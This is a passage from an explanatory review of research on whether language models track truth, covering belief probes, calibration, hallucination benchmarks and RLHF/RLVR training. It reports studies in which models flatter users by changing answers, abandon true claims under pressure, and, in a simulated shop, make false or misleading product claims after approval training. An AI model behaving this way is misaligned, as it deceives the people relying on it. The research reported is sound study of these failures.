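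They conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to the training text. This may be too strong, since enough typos can make a city's name unrecognisable to anyone, and machine translation can introduce errors. But a bilingual person can normally judge a simple factual claim easily in French translation, and translation made the probes perform much worse even though the translated text was no less predictable to the models.

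### Representations of a world

Probes can look for more than true and false. The standard example is Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of moves in a board game. Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* how researchers trained probes to say whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, although nobody had described the board or the rules to the network. The network could not have memorised every possible game, because there are far too many.

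Good prediction doesn't always require a model of the cause. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a model that predicted orbits without recovering Newton's law of gravitation. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the positions of planets quite well for centuries, using circles upon circles and no force. Predicting where a planet will be tomorrow requires only the shape of its path. The law is needed for questions that the path doesn't answer, such as what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy. A language model's shortcuts may likewise go unnoticed until someone asks it a question that they don't cover.

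The invented-language experiments from September 2026 test for abstraction through behaviour instead of probes. Zimmerman and colleagues used three families of rules. The first separates words that merely appear in the prompt from words the model is instructed to use. The second requires the model to disregard similarities in meaning that it would normally follow. The third requires the relations between words to survive translation into completely different forms. For most rules, most of the models moved in the instructed direction.

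The models still often fell back on familiar patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that performance may be limited partly by which kind of plausibility controls the output, rather than by what the model has learned. If so, models sometimes appear to lack knowledge that they have but fail to use.

### Whether the answer depends on the information

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Bao and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark did this in 2023 and found that their truth directions strongly affected the output. Ying and colleagues found that moving the activations along a direction specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, but moving them along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. This suggests that the model may mostly not use the general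 direction, even though a probe can detect it.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. In one example, the researchers tell the model that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX (Nissan did), and then ask who made the car. While the model reasons, they copy its activations into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then writes about Nissan, the activations count towards Nissan's score. They repeat this across layers and positions to get a score for each answer.

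In Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, the scores predicted the final answer. Strengthening one candidate answer inside the model produced that answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time. This is good evidence that internal states drive the model's answers, but those states aren't necessarily assessments of truth. The score measures how prominent "Nissan" is compared with "Fiat", and strengthening the wrong candidate produces the wrong answer.

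### When the model says something else

Models often change an answer to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again, adding that the user was an expert and favoured a particular option. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements hardly distinguished answers the model changed to suit the user from answers it kept. A probe trained on such answers distinguished them almost perfectly, so the model's internal states do differ between the two.

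Ying and colleagues treat the changed answers as lies. Some may be, but a student who hears a professional mathematician choose option A may sincerely change his mind, in which case there is no lie to detect. Post-training seems to make the problem worse whether or not the answers are lies. In the 70B model, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 afterwards.

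To study lying properly, researchers need models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs against their written reasoning. Four lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but on these 13 models, the three that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a judge that read the model's reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

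If a model's answers depend on who is asking, it may not be clear what the model believes. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established claims, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship, questioned whether a language model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence against the claims. Some of the models available in October 2025 accepted that Barcelona was the capital after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Several successors from February 2026 held out for longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which models gave up their original claims.

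These conversations show that a model can change its answer about Spain even though the facts haven't changed, which is a basic failure to track the truth. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for any way to change the model's answer. They also counted a model as giving in if it suspended judgment. A philosophy student who concedes after an hour of argument that nobody can be certain about the Moon landings hasn't said that they were fake, and probably still thinks they happened.

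The bet suggests a better test of belief, which is whether it guides action. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes attributing a belief to a model and checking whether this predicts what the model does in new circumstances. One of its settings is screening for kidney disease. If a model recommends a test for lower-risk patients but not for a patient whose risk it rates as high, its stated estimate is a poor guide to its decisions. Probes can't replace such tests, because the probabilities they assign to related statements show little exact coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result and recommends measuring belief by degrees.

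## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

A careful person can often tell which of their answers are doubtful. A language-model system that could do the same could then run a check, ask a person, or abstain (decline to answer). This is part of what corrective control requires, though recognizing a doubtful answer isn't enough to correct it.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table shows invented results for a model that answered 1,000 questions.

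| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–69% | 100 | 65% | 70% |
| 70–79% | 200 | 75% | 75% |
| 80–89% | 300 | 85% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 85% |

The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.5 percentage points. Overconfidence is average confidence minus overall accuracy, or 85% − 78.5% = 6.5 points. Overconfidence is smaller than the calibration error because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the higher ones.

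A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence informative. If this model had given every answer 78.5% confidence, matching its accuracy, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to double-check. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could even hallucinate every time and have no calibration error if it gave every answer 0% confidence.

Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.04 and a wrong one 0.64, so lower scores are better. A model gets its lowest expected score by reporting the true probability that it is right. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

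Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the tokens of its answer, or by asking it for a number. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) considers asking the true test, because with token probabilities an outside observer infers the uncertainty. Companies often withhold the token probabilities of commercial models, so many recent studies ask the model for its confidence instead.

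In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on average. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed good calibration after pretraining, as the theory of pretraining predicts, but worse calibration after post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the report's calibration charts.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from mid-2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

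The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. This happens whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. For example, a model that is always 80% confident is overconfident on a test where it scores 60% and underconfident on one where it scores 95%. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s.

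To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues told each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true probability from US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability that their guess was within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had an average calibration error of 3.7 points over the whole test, compared with 15.0 for the other models.

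*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that all twelve models it tested were overconfident on hard tasks, by 20 to 63 points. Overconfidence also depended on the wording of the request. On standard tasks, the GPT model was 10.8 points overconfident when asked to rate its confidence, but only 0.4 points when asked to rate its ability.

Models are also more confident in an answer if it seems to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions, which should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total ranged from 135% to 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have proposed it.

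A model's confidence may not reflect its own abilities at all. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If these predictions reflected each model's own abilities, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get that question right. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this on 20 models and six benchmarks. After adjusting for overall accuracy, they found that the predictions contained almost no information about which of two models would do better. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they predicted that they could answer.

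This is a problem for software that sends each question to whichever model predicts that it can answer. It matters less for a single system that checks its own work, because Moran and Whiting wanted to measure how well models predict their success without attempting the task. They discounted an apparent success in mathematics because reasoning models had tried to solve the problem before predicting whether they could. But trying is a good way to find out, and people do it too.

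Models may also have better information about their own accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the models' activations that gave well-calibrated estimates of accuracy, but the models' stated confidence depended on a different, almost unrelated direction. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. As with truth probes, the method's usefulness depends largely on whether it works on new subjects.

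### People on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and five models yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. People got 66% right and expected to get 70%. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, although the better ones were at least as accurate as people.

People were also overconfident when they felt certain, getting only 81% of answers right when they gave 100% confidence. People and models differed at lower confidence. When people gave 50%, they were right 54% of the time. With GPT-4o and o1, accuracy was about 25 points lower when confidence was 10 points lower, so even slight doubt from these models meant an answer was much more likely to be wrong. When Sun and colleagues showed some participants a model's answer and its confidence, the participants became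 more accurate, but their overconfidence nearly tripled.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best newer ones do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without direct access, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models.

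The tie with the volunteer overstates how well the models know when they are likely to be wrong, because the Brier score also rewards knowing more answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right, and would have scored 0.208 in the same way (or slightly more if the true accuracy was 66%, the average of the volunteer's results by category). Knowing which answers were doubtful cut the volunteer's score roughly in half, but cut Gemini's by less than a third. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the comparison doesn't show that the best models know their limits as well as a person does.

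In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and chatbots predicted how well they would do on several tasks, including a picture-guessing game. Both tended to be overconfident, and their success rates were fairly similar. But when the researchers asked afterwards how it had gone, only the people adjusted their estimates. Someone who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16. Noticing that a task went badly often prompts a person to go back over the work.

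### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but each model gave a made-up expansion, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none answered "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" partly blames the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model scores higher by always guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

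On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

An old remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and abstaining earns 0. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

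*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. With a penalty of 3, answering at 60% confidence yields 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% it yields 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so the model should answer. The two choices are equally good at *p* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3, 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

### Stating the penalty in the question

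Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which means including the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess in a quiz and hold back where errors are costly. They tested how this affects the case for a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

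They ran four models on SimpleQA with and without the check. The table compares accuracy under ordinary scoring with the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score, stated penalty | Score with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
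| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, but it reduced wrong answers by much more. The published scores imply that Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. With a stated penalty, the check improved every model's score. It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the researchers had changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

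In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it was instructed to answer only above that level.

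This complicates the explanation based on incentives. The models were told the penalty for an error and still answered too often, so better scoring rules won't be enough unless models can also estimate how likely they are to be right. Perhaps training under open rubrics would teach them this, but the experiment only prompted models that were already trained. It shows which methods a scoring rule would favour but doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards. The consistency check also can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

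### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

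Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% right and a net score of 46. These figures imply that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered, which is a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left 37% unanswered or partly answered.

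Which model is more reliable depends on the cost of an error. If errors cost nothing, Fable wins by about nine points. If they cost three points each, Fable's results are worth about 2 and Carbon's about 45. (Fable might have abstained more if the questions had stated such a penalty.)

A low hallucination rate is impressive only in a model that also answers many questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October results, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters and presumably declined almost every question.

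Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best had 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 33, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44. Carbon's 54 is a larger improvement than it looks, because the October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

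More accurate models have not always been more willing to abstain instead of guessing. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, the most of any model in one earlier Artificial Analysis table, but its net score was 20. It must have got about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on very few.

These are rates for recall, and they shouldn't be applied to systems that look up answers, which need a test of their own.

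### Training for calibrated confidence

Standard training on checked answers has the same flaw as ordinary tests, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a justified answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, it gains 1 when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it gives 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36.

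An answer with a probability *p* of being right receives an average reward of *p*² if the model reports that probability, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This isn't true of every proper scoring rule. If the reward used the logarithmic score instead, the model could gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would receive −0.19 on average, while an obviously wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would receive 0.

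Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from most examples, so the model had to detect when information was missing. The table compares the results with those of standard training, on these questions and six other sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
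| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the questions it trained on, the model became almost perfectly calibrated but lost about one percentage point of accuracy. On other questions, standard training made calibration worse, while the new reward roughly halved the original error. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large, because confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average.

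More recent work supports this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training removed nearly all wrong answers with confidence above 70% on one set of factual questions, without reducing accuracy, though some errors remained at moderate confidence. It concludes that the pretrained model already contains the relevant signal and that training mainly teaches it to express that signal. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate how often it can solve a given kind of problem before it reasons, and how likely its particular solution is to be right afterwards. The method improved calibration in mathematics and question answering with little loss of performance.

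All of this training requires questions with known answers. For a question that nobody has answered yet, the value of a model's confidence depends on how well the training transfers to it, and Damani and colleagues' results were weakest on transfer.

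## What training on approval and on checked answers adds

Most post-training rewards either replies that people rate highly (RLHF) or answers that pass an automatic check (RLVR), rather than calibrated confidence. Premise 3 of the plausibility argument is that neither kind of reward makes a system track truth.

### How comparisons become a reward

In RLHF, the reward model learns from raters' comparisons to give every reply a score *r*, so that the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

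1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If 70% of raters prefer A, its score should be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

(average score) − β × (drift from the starting model).

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model can produce strange text that scores well with the reward model but that no rater would like.

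Under this objective, the best policy's odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β). Suppose a model, when asked how long goldfish remember things, answers "months" 80% of the time and "seconds" 20% of the time. If 70% of raters believe the misconception that the answer is "seconds" and choose accordingly, and β is 0.25, the best policy answers "seconds" 88% of the time. If only 30% of raters believe it, the same training reduces "seconds" to less than 1%.

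The facts about goldfish memory affect this result only through what the raters believe. RLHF can therefore make a model more accurate when raters know the answer or look it up, but when they can't check, it rewards whatever convinces them.

### A shop where the customer cannot check

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a simulated shop. The assistant has information about the products' features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks about a particular feature. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

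| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This comes close to measuring sensitivity directly. Before RLHF, the model made the claim 76 percentage points more often when it was true than when it was false, but after RLHF the difference was only 30 points.

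The model seems to have kept the information but stopped reporting it. To estimate its belief, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability *p* it gave to the feature being present. They then compared *p* with the claim *y* that the model made to the customer (1 for "has it", 0 for "lacks it"). Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|.

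An index of 0 means the claims depend entirely on the beliefs, and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores 0, because he always claims the opposite of what he believes. This matches Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285.

The change in the index is more informative than its level, because even a sincere model can score above 0. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it always claimed whatever it thought more likely, the correlation between its beliefs and claims would be 0.87 and the index 0.13. The measured belief is also only the model's answer to a differently worded question, so it may not be what the model really thinks.

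RLHF also made paltering (saying true things in order to mislead) more common. For example, a model might tell an investor that a fund has had strong returns without mentioning its high risks. A fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately would miss this. Liang and colleagues estimate that paltering did nearly twice as much damage to customers' decisions after RLHF as before.

The shop is an extreme case, because the customer can't check anything and the reward comes before the product arrives. RLHF increased four kinds of misleading language by 27% to 58% there, but by only 8% to 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. A language model counted the misleading language, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with each other very little. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can weaken the connection between what a model has been told and what it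 says. It doesn't measure today's commercial assistants, which are much larger and have had other training as well.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is another predictable result of rewarding approval, because a rater who has stated an opinion may prefer a reply that agrees with it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces how researchers have measured it. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then studied five assistants, checking whether their replies matched users' views, deferred to users' factual claims, or copied users' mistakes.

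Newer tests separate these behaviours. SYCON Bench measures how soon and how often a model changes its position under repeated pressure. ELEPHANT measures how much a model confirms the image users want to have of themselves. A model could keep giving the right capital of Spain under pressure and still tell every user that they were right in a quarrel with a flatmate, and a single sycophancy rate would hide that difference. Only SYCON Bench bears directly on factual accuracy.

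Training can do harm even when raters hold no false beliefs. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* reporting that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in *Science* reporting that sycophantic AI promotes dependence in its users. If so, a company that trains on its users' approval may profit from flattering them, which is what Tufekci warned about.

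### One update with checked answers

RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, *V*, which returns 1 if an attempt passes the automatic check and 0 if it fails. The objective is

*J* = E[*V*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* is a training problem and *y* is the model's attempt at it. As Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out, this is simply the probability that the model solves a random training problem on its first try.

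A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One update on one problem works like this:

1. The model makes eight attempts. They differ because it samples its tokens at random.
2. The verifier accepts two of them. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
3. The algorithm subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
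4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the problem has no effect on the weights.

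Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correct answers, whereas pretraining aims at likely text. If nine in ten writers get a puzzle wrong, pretraining favours the wrong answer, while RLVR gives it no reward. A correct solution earns the full reward even if nobody has ever written it down.

But if the verifier compares attempts with a stored answer that is wrong, the model learns the mistake. Step 4 also gives the same credit to every token in an attempt, so when a solution contains a bad step but ends with the right number, the bad step becomes more probable too. And the verifier can judge only the attempts the model makes, which at the start of training come from what the model learned by predicting text.

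Some developers also keep the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, found that reward collapsed when they trained a 104-billion-parameter model without it. They did drop the penalty in a later stage, when the model was more stable.

### New ability, or easier access to old ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

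Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RLVR, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average first-try accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and image reasoning, but base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation,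 which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, exceeded that bound.

A model with hundreds of attempts may hit on the right number by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct, and reported that base models frequently reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky answers by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that their base model solved. These findings are compatible, since a model may produce one sound solution among many lucky ones. Luck also can't explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes every unit test.

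Chen, Zheng and colleagues raise a better objection, that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, so it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's attempts less varied. In their run, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the problems raised first-try accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

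Over the same run, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's. This is evidence of new ability, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the problems the base model failed may have been very hard for it rather than impossible.

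*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on borderline problems, where correct solutions are rare. The model can settle on a wrong approach before it has produced a right one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, for instance, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time.

The amount of exploration matters too. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using 16 attempts per problem, and the model's performance levelled off at about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training that model with 512 attempts per problem, and its performance rose again. Some of the limits that researchers have attributed to RLVR may therefore come from too little exploration during training.

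*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers turned an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RLVR made no progress, as the update rule predicts, because eight or sixteen attempts that all fail provide no signal. The researchers then gave partial credit for each unit test that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved the whole family.

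The base model's zero successes in 12,800 attempts suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000, and training raised that to nearly every time. Defenders of the upper bound could still call this "sharpening", on the grounds that the base model already had a tiny chance of producing the solutions, but that definition would also cover most of what people call learning.

### What the 2026 studies add

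Tang and colleagues ran RLVR on a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than those in the earlier studies. Early in training, the model solved a growing share of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share then levelled off, while first-try accuracy kept rising. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. They also call the pretrained model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound", but a plateau in one run can't establish that.

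Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on school mathematics. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But by Yue and colleagues' test, a rising pass@256 counts against the view that training only sharpens existing abilities. Bangera and Gupta's better evidence is that probes for reasoning mistakes worked no better at the end of training than at the start. Still, generalising from a small model that improved by only three points would be risky.

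Part of the disagreement disappears when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", in which the probability of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 100-step solution about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training that only made familiar steps more reliable would therefore let a model complete long tasks that it almost never completed before.

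The steps also have to fit together, and researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach this. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that it can, provided the model has already learned the component skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that those skills weren't enough. A model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that had the skills but had never seen them combined didn't improve at all.

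Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates or amplifies ability depends on what the base model can do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, training amplifies them. If it can do the parts but not combine them, it needs help combining them, and if it lacks the parts, it has to acquire them first. Qu has tested this only on synthetic tasks with three small models, but it fits the results above better than either side's general claim. On this view, the training before RLVR also matters more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an intermediate training stage beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems with the same amount of computing.

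Premise 3 does not depend on where a model's ability came from. A model that gave the right answer in 2% of its attempts and now gives it in 90% has become more truthful on that problem. The origin matters more for whether such training can take models beyond what people have written.

### Passing the check without solving the problem

Verifiers make mistakes, and some kinds do much more damage than others. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate *a* and rejects right ones at a rate *b*, terms that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use to correct for such errors. A model with accuracy *p* then has an average reward of

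*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

With *a* at 10% and *b* at 20%, this is 0.1 + 0.7*p*. The reward still rises with accuracy, so training favors correct answers, though random errors make it less efficient.

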